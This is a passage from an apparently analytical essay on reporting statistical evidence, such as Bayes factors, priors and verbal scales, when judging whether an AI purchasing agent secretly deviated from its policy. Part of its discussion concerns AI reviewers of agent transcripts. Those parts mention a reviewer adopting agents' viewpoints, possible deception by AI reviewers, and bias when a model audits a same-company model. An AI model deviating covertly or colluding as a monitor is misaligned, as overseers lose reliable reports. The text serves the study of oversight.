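The jury convicted Adams, but in *Regina v Adams* (1996) the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because, as Dawid explains, the judge had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use the formula. The court also condemned the method. Lord Justice Rose said that jurors reach a conclusion by "their individual common sense and knowledge of the world". He added that they might agree on how convincing an alibi was and still attach different numbers to it, and that an average of their numbers would represent nobody's view. The Open University notes that these remarks were not binding because neither side had raised the point in the appeal.

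At the retrial the defence tried again, with a questionnaire on which jurors could enter their own probabilities. The jury convicted Adams again. His second appeal failed in 1997. According to LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), the court ruled that such theorems only confused and distracted juries in straightforward rape cases.

The court's worry about averaging is serious, and it also applies to a panel that judges an operator. Suppose three panel members hear that the Bayes factor is 148, and their priors for deviation are 1%, 10% and 50%. Their posteriors are 60%, 94% and 99%. If the panel averages the priors and then applies the Bayes factor, it gets 97%. If it averages the posteriors, it gets 85%. With a threshold of 95%, the panel would find deviation only if it averaged the priors.

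The panel can avoid this problem by voting instead of averaging. A posterior of 95% requires a prior of about 11%, so each member only has to decide whether the other evidence makes deviation at least that probable. In this example, the panel rejects the accusation by two votes to one.

Other objections from *Adams* are weaker here. Jurors decide one case and give no reasons, but a platform adjudicator may hear hundreds of similar accusations, can publish reasons, and can compare past decisions with evidence that emerged later. Audits can also supply some of the numbers, whereas nobody can measure how often a guilty man's girlfriend gives him an alibi.

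Three months after the first *Adams* ruling, the Court of Appeal recommended a simpler explanation in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), which concerned a different Adams. The judge should tell jurors roughly how many men in the area would match the DNA, perhaps four or five. The judge should then ask whether all the evidence makes them sure that the defendant left the stain, rather than one of the other matching men. For the purchasing agent, the analyst could say that among 100,000 honest operators with the 15% policy, about 108 would have exactly nine affiliated purchases in twenty.

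This explanation omits the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true. A guilty man's DNA is almost certain to match, so the jury needs to hear only how often an innocent man's DNA would match. But an agent with the 40% policy makes exactly nine affiliated purchases only 16% of the time, so the analyst should report that figure too.

### Who supplies the prior

Most forensic scientists would leave the prior to the adjudicator, and Hicks and colleagues divide the roles as Cuellar does. One advantage is that the analyst's figure doesn't depend on how common deviation is. The 2023 study *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out that the base rate affects the share of positive findings that are correct but doesn't affect the likelihood ratio.

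Reporting a Bayes factor instead of a posterior probability also means the analyst doesn't have to choose a prior, which they often lack the facts to do. Hicks and colleagues describe a doping case in which the DNA in a urine sample was similar to the athlete's but not identical. A scientist found that the result was about a billion times more probable if the sample came from the athlete's sister than if it came from an unrelated person, and reported a 99.9999999% probability that it was the sister's. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister, only a half-sister. An analyst could similarly report near-certainty that an operator had secretly changed its agent's instructions, without knowing that the operator rents the agent and has no access to its instructions.

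An adjudicator who receives only a Bayes factor may treat it as the final odds. A table of posteriors for several priors makes this mistake harder to make. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) quotes a wording that other forensic scientists proposed for a Bayes factor of a thousand. In it, the expert explains that the findings multiply the reader's prior odds by a thousand, so even odds would become a thousand to one, and smaller prior odds would lead to less. Giving only the even-odds example may do more harm than good, because careless readers would assume that prior anyway.

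Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, give a better example, with two very different priors. Suppose a comparison of bullets has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the gun is one of 100,000 that are equally likely to have fired the bullet, the odds that it did so are only about 1 to 10. If it is one of four, they are about 3,300 to 1. (The paper gives 2,500, because it multiplies by the probability of 1/4 instead of the odds of 1 to 3.)

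For the purchasing agent, the analyst could attach a table with the posteriors given earlier for priors of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, which range from 13% to 97%. A row for a prior of 11% should show where the accusation would meet a 95% threshold. If the analyst chose the other rows, listing only priors of 20% and above would make the accusation look safe. A platform should therefore set those other rows once for all cases.

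A third possibility is to state one base rate for operators of this kind and calculate a single posterior from it. This figure is the easiest to use, but it is also the most likely to be wrong, because the audits of model endpoints gave base rates from 12% to 81%, depending on which services the auditors tested and how they corrected for errors. A single posterior conceals that uncertainty and makes the analyst appear to decide the case.

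The best arrangement is probably to combine the first two methods and keep any base rate separate. The analyst reports the Bayes factor with the table. Someone else, such as the platform's audit office, publishes the base rate with its source and margin of error. An adjudicator who distrusts the base rate can then reject it without discarding the analysis of the log.

### Whether one number is enough

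The model report gives both a single Bayes factor and a range. Some forensic statisticians would call the range unnecessary, while others consider the single number misleading without it.

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object to an expert supplying one likelihood ratio for others to use. Bayes' rule describes how a person should update their beliefs using their own prior odds and likelihood ratio, and two reasonable people can calculate different ratios from the same data. An adjudicator who multiplies their own prior odds by the expert's ratio combines two people's opinions, which the theory does not justify.

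Lund and Iyer illustrate this with fragments of glass found on a suspect. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the fragments' optical measurements if the glass came from a broken window at the scene with their probability if it came from elsewhere. It therefore depends on how common such glass is, which a statistician has to estimate from 2,269 other samples. Smoothing the data from those samples in three ways gave ratios of 196, 184 and 72. When they also varied the assumed shape of the measurement errors, the range widened.

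In a second example, with simulated fingerprints, a computer program scored 100,000 pairs of prints from different fingers, and none scored above 36. For a score of 37, the data give a minimum for the likelihood ratio but no maximum, because nobody knows how rarely different fingers would reach that score. An auditor would face the same problem with a test that had never flagged an honest agent.

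Lund and Iyer propose that experts list several sets of assumptions, from strict to loose, and report the range of ratios under each. They call the result an "uncertainty pyramid", because the range widens as the assumptions loosen. For the purchasing agent it could look like this:

| Assumptions | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Alternative rate of 40%, separate choices | 148 |
| Any alternative rate from 30% to 60%, separate choices | 60 to 164 |
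| Same rates, choices made singly or about two at a time | 8 to 164 |
| Any alternative rate above 15% | near 0 to 164 |

The third row matters most if the analyst has not tested whether the purchases are independent.

Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary also titled *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, reply that the likelihood ratio is the only logical measure of the value of evidence. Their argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. It assumes that the value of the evidence depends only on x, the probability of the evidence under one proposition, and y, its probability under the other. Adding an irrelevant fact with probability θ, such as the result of a coin toss (θ = 1/2), changes these probabilities to θx and θy, but should not change the value of the evidence. Only a function of the ratio x/y satisfies this for every θ.

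The proof is sound, and it shows that anyone who has settled on x and y should combine them as a ratio. But it doesn't answer the objection, because Lund and Iyer are concerned with people who have not settled on the same x and y. The proof doesn't help an adjudicator decide whether to trust the analyst's values.

The Bayes factor of 44 for the purchasing agent, which averages over every possible affiliated rate, is correct for someone who finds all those rates equally plausible. An adjudicator who thinks that secret policies rarely exceed 60% needs to know how the figure would change. Some Bayesians, whom Lund and Iyer also discuss, object that a range around a likelihood ratio makes no sense because the expert has already taken all uncertainty into account in calculating it. But that calculation depends on which rates the expert finds plausible, and the adjudicator may disagree.

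Lund and Iyer (2022) suggest that the adjudicator treat the expert's report as evidence in its own right and ask how probable such a report would be under each proposition. The answer depends on how often experts make mistakes. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 cases involving an honest operator, an analyst uses the wrong log or misreads the claimed policy and so reports nine affiliated purchases. The probability of such a report about an honest operator then rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0021, and the Bayes factor falls from 148 to about 77.

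An analyst's mistakes matter far more when the reported Bayes factor is huge. The replay of the purchasing agent's random draws gave a factor of about 9.5 billion. If an analyst would wrongly report such a result for 1 in 1,000 honest operators, the report gives the adjudicator a Bayes factor of at most 1,000, however large the reported number is. Having a second analyst repeat the work independently would therefore strengthen the evidence more than a longer replay would.

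An adjudicator who judged reports only by experts' error rates would ignore what the expert actually found. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, a 2024 paper, calls this "feature agnosticism". A match to a rare DNA profile would count for no more than a match to a common one, and twelve affiliated purchases by the purchasing agent, with a Bayes factor of about 8,000, would count for no more than nine. The adjudicator needs both the Bayes factor for the particular log and evidence of how often such analyses are wrong.

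### Words that overstate the evidence

Many experts report the strength of evidence in words, often because they lack the data to calculate a number. Two recent studies compared these verbal reports with the experts' performance in tests where the researchers knew the right answers.

Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed tests in which professional examiners judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They pooled the examiners' answers to each pair to estimate how strongly the group leaned towards "same person". They then calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that degree of support would be if the photographs showed the same person than if they showed different people. In one test, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs. For the pair with the most support, 30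 examiners chose "strong support", the highest label available, but the likelihood ratio was about 27. On a scale from the Association of Forensic Science Providers, a British body, "strong" means a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000.

In other tests, examiners saw the range of ratios for each label printed beside it. Across the pairs where the evidence favoured a match, a median of 75% of examiners still chose a label whose range was above the calculated ratio.

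The firearms study by Aggadi and colleagues used a test in which 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners reported an "identification" for 77% of bullets from the same gun and 0.79% of bullets from different guns, so the word had a likelihood ratio of about 97 for bullets. The ratio for cartridge cases was 92. For some pairs that most examiners identified, the ratio was below 10. A draft American standard equates "identification" with "extremely strong support", which would mean a ratio above a million on a scale used for DNA.

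These ratios have limits. According to Aggadi and colleagues' summary, Morrison (2025) objected that the pooled answers in the firearms study may not represent any individual examiner. The face tests included deliberately difficult pairs, and the ratio of 27 rests on only eight pairs of different people. Both studies measure the value of examiners' opinions, which may be lower than that of the faces or bullets themselves. Even with these limits, the gap between 27 and 1,000 should still worry anyone who relies on the labels.

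Even a well-calibrated expert can mislead, because the same word means different things on different scales. The purchasing agent's log has a Bayes factor of 66 against a 60% policy and 148 against a 40% policy. Four scales that the two studies and the UK guidance describe would treat these values as follows:

| Scale | Words for 66 | Words for 148 | Where "very strong" begins |
|---|---|---|---|
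| UK Regulator | more probable | much more probable | not used |
| Association of Forensic Science Providers | moderate | moderately strong | 10,000 |
| Lee and Wagenmakers (statistics) | very strong | above "very strong" | 30 |
| US working group on DNA | below "very strong" | below "very strong" | 1 million |

An accuser could honestly call a Bayes factor of 66 "very strong evidence", and the operator could just as honestly call it "moderate". The UK scale avoids both labels by saying that the observations are "more probable" under one proposition than under the other. A hurried reader might still think that the proposition itself is more probable, so shortening this wording is risky.

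The scale can also give the same data different labels. Two of the three ratios for the glass fragments, 184 and 196, would count as "much more probable", but the third, 72, would count only as "more probable". The Forensic Science Regulator leaves values near a boundary to the expert's judgement and recommends printing the whole scale in the report, so that readers can see where the result falls. An analyst can usually calculate a ratio for an agent's log, and any verbal label should accompany that number rather than replace it.

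## How people and AI systems read statistical evidence

An adjudicator can misinterpret a correct number or label. Psychologists have tested this mostly on students and paid online participants, who read about an invented crime and estimate the probability that the suspect is guilty.

### Two opposite fallacies

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) named both the prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite, the *defence attorney's fallacy*. The latter treats a match as worthless because other people would match too. If 1% of people share the attacker's blood type, a lawyer may argue that a match proves almost nothing because 10,000 people in a city of a million would match. This ignores the fact that hardly any of the other 9,999 are suspects. An operator commits the same fallacy by dismissing a log with nine affiliated purchases because 108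 of every 100,000 honest operators would have one too. Such a log can still raise the probability of deviation from 0.1% to 13%.

In Thompson and Schumann's first experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a robber in a ski mask and on average put the probability of the suspect's guilt at 25%. They then read that the suspect's hair matched a hair in the mask, and estimated again. An expert told half of them that an innocent man would have only a 2% chance of matching, and told the rest that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Thompson and Schumann counted a final answer of exactly 98% as the prosecutor's fallacy and an unchanged estimate as the defence attorney's fallacy.

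| | "2% chance if innocent" (72 students) | "2% of people, about 20,000" (72 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 16 (22.2%) | 3 (4.2%) |
| Defence attorney's fallacy | 6 (8.3%) | 12 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 50 | 57 |
| Average final estimate | 72% | 53% |

Overall, 13% of the students committed the prosecutor's fallacy and 12.5% committed the defence attorney's fallacy. The 13% figure is rough, because a student who started at 50% and applied Bayes' rule correctly would also have reached 98%.

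The second wording nearly eliminated the prosecutor's fallacy, but it also moved the students' average estimate further from the right answer. Applying Bayes' rule to their own starting estimates gives an average of 93%. That figure assumes that a guilty man's hair always matches and that the laboratory makes no mistakes, so some of the gap may be reasonable caution.

In the second experiment, 73 students read about a murder in which the killer and a suspect shared a blood type found in 1 person in 100. Before the blood test, a detective had put the probability of the suspect's guilt at 10%. Each student read one argument for the prosecutor's fallacy and one for the defence attorney's fallacy. The prosecutor's argument was accepted by 21 students and the defence attorney's by 50, while 16 rejected both. When asked what the detective's estimate should be after the test, 48 students (66%) answered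 at least once that it should not change, and three (4%) answered at least once that it should be 99%. The average answer was 28%, and the correct answer was 92%.

Nearly half of the students who had so far read only the prosecutor's argument also said the blood test should change nothing. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students noticed something wrong with the argument and rejected the evidence along with it. An accuser who overstates how strongly a log supports the accusation may therefore lead an adjudicator to ignore the log.

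### Match probabilities, ratios and words

*Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) compared three ways of reporting the same evidence. The 541 participants, American adults from an online labour pool, read about a sexual assault in which either DNA or a shoeprint matched the suspect. An expert gave a match probability (the share of people or shoes that would match), a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. The evidence was either moderate (1 in 100, a ratio of 100, or "moderate support") or very strong (1 in a million, a ratio of a million, or "very strong support").

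Participants gave a verdict and estimated the probability of guilt both before and after they read about the match. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) use the term *effective likelihood ratio* for the final odds divided by the initial odds. This ratio measures the weight a reader actually gave the evidence. If an adjudicator raises their estimate from 1% to 10% after seeing the purchasing agent's log, the effective ratio is 11, although the analyst reported 148.

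For the shoeprint, participants who typed their odds as a number had these average effective ratios, after Thompson and Newman capped extreme answers:

| Expert's format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Words | 2.0 | 1.4 |

People gave stronger evidence more weight only when the expert gave a match probability. (The fall from 4.4 to 1.3 could easily be due to chance.) Similarly, the strength of the evidence affected the conviction rate only when the expert gave a match probability.

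This advantage depends partly on how the researchers asked the question. About half of the participants chose from a list of 17 probabilities, on which each step changed the odds about tenfold. For them, the format made no significant difference. They moved up about one step for moderate evidence and two for very strong evidence, which correspond to ratios of 10 and 100. Among those who typed a number, the median effective ratio was only 1.5, perhaps because most typed one or two digits. Thompson and Newman consider the list more accurate, but say it may exaggerate how far people change their minds.

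Treating a ratio of a million as if it were 100 can be reasonable. A reader who thinks that 1 in 100 innocent suspects would match because of a laboratory error or planted evidence should give the match a ratio of at most 100, however rare the DNA profile is. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely they thought such errors were. The changes on the list were close to what those answers implied for DNA, but too small by a factor of about 30 for shoeprints. Thompson and Newman suspect that people also judge whether a technique seems credible, and that television and news reports have taught them to trust DNA. Few adjudicators will have heard of a statistical analysis of an agent's log, so they may undervalue it as participants undervalued the shoeprints.

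Participants also judged whether statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony. Two statements swapped the conditional probabilities. One was that the DNA was a hundred times more likely to have come from the suspect than from a random person. Among participants who had read a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one of these two statements, compared with 78% of those who had read a match probability and 26% of those who had read only words. The statements contained numbers that the last group had never seen, so its lower rate does not show that words prevent the fallacy. About half of all participants accepted the defence attorney's fallacy, and 28% accepted both kinds of error. Participants nonetheless rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average.

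Of the later participants, 64% accepted a statement with swapped conditionals, compared with the 13% and 4% who committed the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987. This does not mean that people have become worse at statistics, because the 1987 students had to produce the fallacious number themselves, whereas the later participants only had to accept a sentence that resembled what the expert had said, and some probably took it for a paraphrase. Still, of those who accepted only the swapped conditionals, 32% voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy.

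### Large ratios that readers treat alike

If an operator starts with a 1% probability that an agent deviated from its policy, a Bayes factor (likelihood ratio) of 10 raises it to 9%, and one of 100,000 raises it to 99.9%. Readers often miss this difference. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) describes a 2018 fingerprint experiment by Garrett and colleagues in which mock jurors given different ratios, from 10 to 100,000, did not differ significantly in how likely they thought it was that the suspect had left the prints. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes a similar result from the psychologist Kristy Martire, whose mock jurors found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating.

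The answer scale can hide differences. When Rogers and Vanderplas had 569 people read testimony about a bullet comparison, ratings of its reliability clustered near the top of the scale whatever the testimony said. If jurors already trust fingerprints that much, a higher ratio can't raise their ratings much further. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the effective ratios for shoeprints were low and still did not rise with the strength of the evidence.

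People can mistake weak evidence of guilt for evidence of innocence. NASW reports that in Martire's research, more than half of the participants thought the defendant less likely to be guilty after an expert described incriminating evidence as "weak or limited". Thompson and Newman saw this in only 6% to 8% of their participants, but their weakest label was "moderate". The purchasing agent's log has a Bayes factor of 6.8 for a 20% policy, which is "weak or limited" support on the British scale that Thompson and Newman used. An adjudicator who saw only those words might count the log in the operator's favour.

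Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested numerical likelihood ratios on laypeople, and concluded that the research does not show which presentation is best. None of the papers tested verbal likelihood ratios, such as "the observations are much more probable if A is true than if B is true". The UK guidance recommends that form, but the case for it rests on logic rather than these experiments.

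Explaining what a likelihood ratio means has not helped people much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert's testimony with or without an explanation. Slightly more of those who heard the explanation updated their odds by the ratio the expert gave, but the explanation did not reduce the prosecutor's fallacy.

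Experts also swap conditional probabilities. *Current state* cites a US survey that asked 54 people about the questions DNA experts face in court on how DNA got somewhere. 53% of them would answer in general terms that often swapped the conditionals, for example by calling one scenario more probable than another. An analyst who can calculate a Bayes factor correctly may still misstate it under questioning.

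### Counting operators

*Natural frequencies* express a probability problem as counts in a single group, with the base rate included. For instance, "of 1,000 operators, 10 deviate" replaces a prior of 1%. The next step is to count how many operators of each kind would have the log in question. Among 1,000 operators, only one or two of each kind would have exactly nine affiliated purchases in twenty, so a group of 100,000 is easier to use:

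| Operators that deviate, out of 100,000 | Deviating operators with this log | Honest operators with this log | Share of these logs that come from deviating operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 108 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 160 | 107 | 60% |
| 20,000 | 3,195 | 86 | 97% |

With counts, the reader doesn't have to multiply odds or keep two conditional probabilities apart. In the middle row, 267 operators have this log, of whom 160 deviate and 107 are honest. Seeing both groups helps the reader avoid treating the log as near-proof of deviation (the prosecutor's fallacy) or dismissing it as evidence (the defence attorney's fallacy).

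The best evidence here that counts help is a 1987 study in which the rate of the prosecutor's fallacy fell from 22.2% to 4.2% when people were given counts. A 2001 study by Koehler, which Rogers and Vanderplas summarise, also supports this. Participants had to say how many people in a population of 500,000 would match a DNA sample. Of those who read the match rate as a frequency, 60.7% answered correctly, compared with 42.1% of those who read it as a probability. The probability group was also more likely to believe that the DNA was the suspect's.

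But neither study tested a table like the one above. Both gave counts of people who would match by chance, but not of how many suspects are guilty. Such counts remind readers that innocent people can match, which may explain why the defence attorney's fallacy was twice as common with the second wording in the 1987 study (though the difference was only marginally significant). They do not reliably prevent the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Newman's expert also described the match probability as "one in one hundred people", and most of that group still accepted a statement that swapped the conditionals.

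A full set of natural frequencies needs a base rate, which forensic rules leave to the adjudicator. An analyst might try to avoid choosing one by comparing groups of equal size, reporting correctly that about 16,000 of 100,000 deviating operators would have this log, compared with 108 of 100,000 honest ones. But a reader who adds the two groups together will conclude that over 99% of such logs come from deviating operators, which assumes that half of all operators deviate. The table gives several base rates, which avoids this problem without requiring the analyst to choose one.

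### AI systems as adjudicators

An AI adjudicator can easily multiply odds, but it also has to accept that a base rate is relevant. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025 version) do so. Both models are old, so the results may not hold for those of late 2026.

The main experiment had 840 sessions per model. In each session, the model received a description of a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated the probability that the man was the pilot. It then received the information that one of the two had talked to air traffic control, and estimated the probability again. Both models gave the man a higher probability at first, in line with the base rate, and then changed their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

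After some unrelated questions, the models rated a person who had made a similar judgement. This person knew that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On seven-point scales for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, the lowest possible. The 348 people in the original experiment gave median ratings of 3 to 4.

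Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the surgery example is a poor test of it. In another experiment, both models almost always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor, and the base rate would make no difference. So by the models' own estimates, the person they rated was wrong. The results for other jobs are harder to explain this way. Many people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the base rate matters, yet both models also condemned someone who said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had. People judged the statement about butchers more leniently than the one about doctors, but the models were about equally harsh on both.

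An AI adjudicator might similarly mark down an analyst who points out that discounted relays fail more audits than others. This is a guess, because the models may have been reacting to sexism rather than to base rates in general. Anyone planning to use an AI adjudicator can test this by giving it the same case with and without the base rate and comparing how it rates the analyst.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. In an experiment with a doctor and a nurse, Claude's final estimate was 100% in all 210 sessions that began by asking how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. When that question came last, the median estimate was 95%. It is safer to have the AI system record a prior and a Bayes factor separately, with reasons for each, and let ordinary software multiply them.

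A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a different weakness. When it reviewed agents for METR's Hugging Face investigation, it often adopted their viewpoint. This was an impression, not a measured rate, but adopting an agent's viewpoint can change the Bayes factor a reviewer assigns. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in its transcript that independent suppliers were out of stock. A reviewer who believes this will no longer find nine affiliated purchases surprising under the 15% policy, and the Bayes factor may fall from 148 to close to 1. But if a deviating agent is as likely as an honest one to write that sentence, the sentence itself has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not affect the reviewer's conclusion until somebody checks the stock records. METR also warned that it had no safeguard against its AI reviewers being deceptive. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model is biased when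 it audits another model from the same company.

### People who rely on AI advice

In many disputes a person will decide with advice from an AI system, and either can make base-rate errors. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants answered, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. They did this with two versions of the system, one trained on a balanced set of cases and the other on a set with too many dengue cases.

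The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to tell when to follow the advice. It also reinforced their tendency to ignore how much rarer dengue is than a cold, which balanced data could help to reduce. The study was small, and von Felten and colleagues inferred base-rate neglect from how often participants chose each disease. They also collected probability estimates from participants but left them out of the paper.

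AI reviewers of agent transcripts could mislead people in the same way, because their training examples may contain far more misconduct than real use does. Suppose a reviewer was trained on a set in which half the transcripts contained misconduct, and it gives a new transcript a 95% probability of misconduct. If that figure is accurate for the training set, it implies a Bayes factor of 19. If only 1% of transcripts in real use contain misconduct, the correct probability is about 16%. An adjudicator who doesn't consider the base rate has no reason to question the 95%. The reviewer should therefore report the Bayes factor, or at least the base rate it assumed.

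### Which reporting choices have experimental support

The experiments give some support for adding counts to a conditional probability, so the analyst should say how many honest operators would have the same log. Because such counts may encourage the defence attorney's fallacy, the analyst should also give the number of deviating operators with that log. The experiments also support giving a number with any verbal label, especially when the evidence is weak.

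These findings give less reason to rely on explanations. A warning that the Bayes factor is not the probability of deviation is still worth including, because it is true and takes only one sentence, but the video experiment suggests that many readers will confuse the two anyway.

The argument for reporting a Bayes factor, instead of only the probability of the log under the claimed policy, rests on logic, and the 2015 experiment even found some advantage for match probabilities. But a format that people understand more easily is no improvement if it gives them the wrong number. An adjudicator who knew only that nine affiliated purchases have a probability of 0.0011 under the claimed policy might take the evidence to be about 925 to 1, when it is 148 to 1.

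The case for leaving the prior to the adjudicator also rests on logic. Cuellar recommends this approach but notes that laypeople can find likelihood ratios difficult, and the low effective ratios in the experiments suggest that few people would multiply the odds correctly unaided. A table of posteriors for different priors does the multiplication for them. Morrison and colleagues discuss such tables as a possible aid but do not consider the best presentation settled.

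A platform that handles many accusations could test which reporting formats its adjudicators interpret most accurately. It could simulate logs from honest and deviating agents at a known base rate, report them in different formats, and compare the adjudicators' estimates with the correct probabilities.
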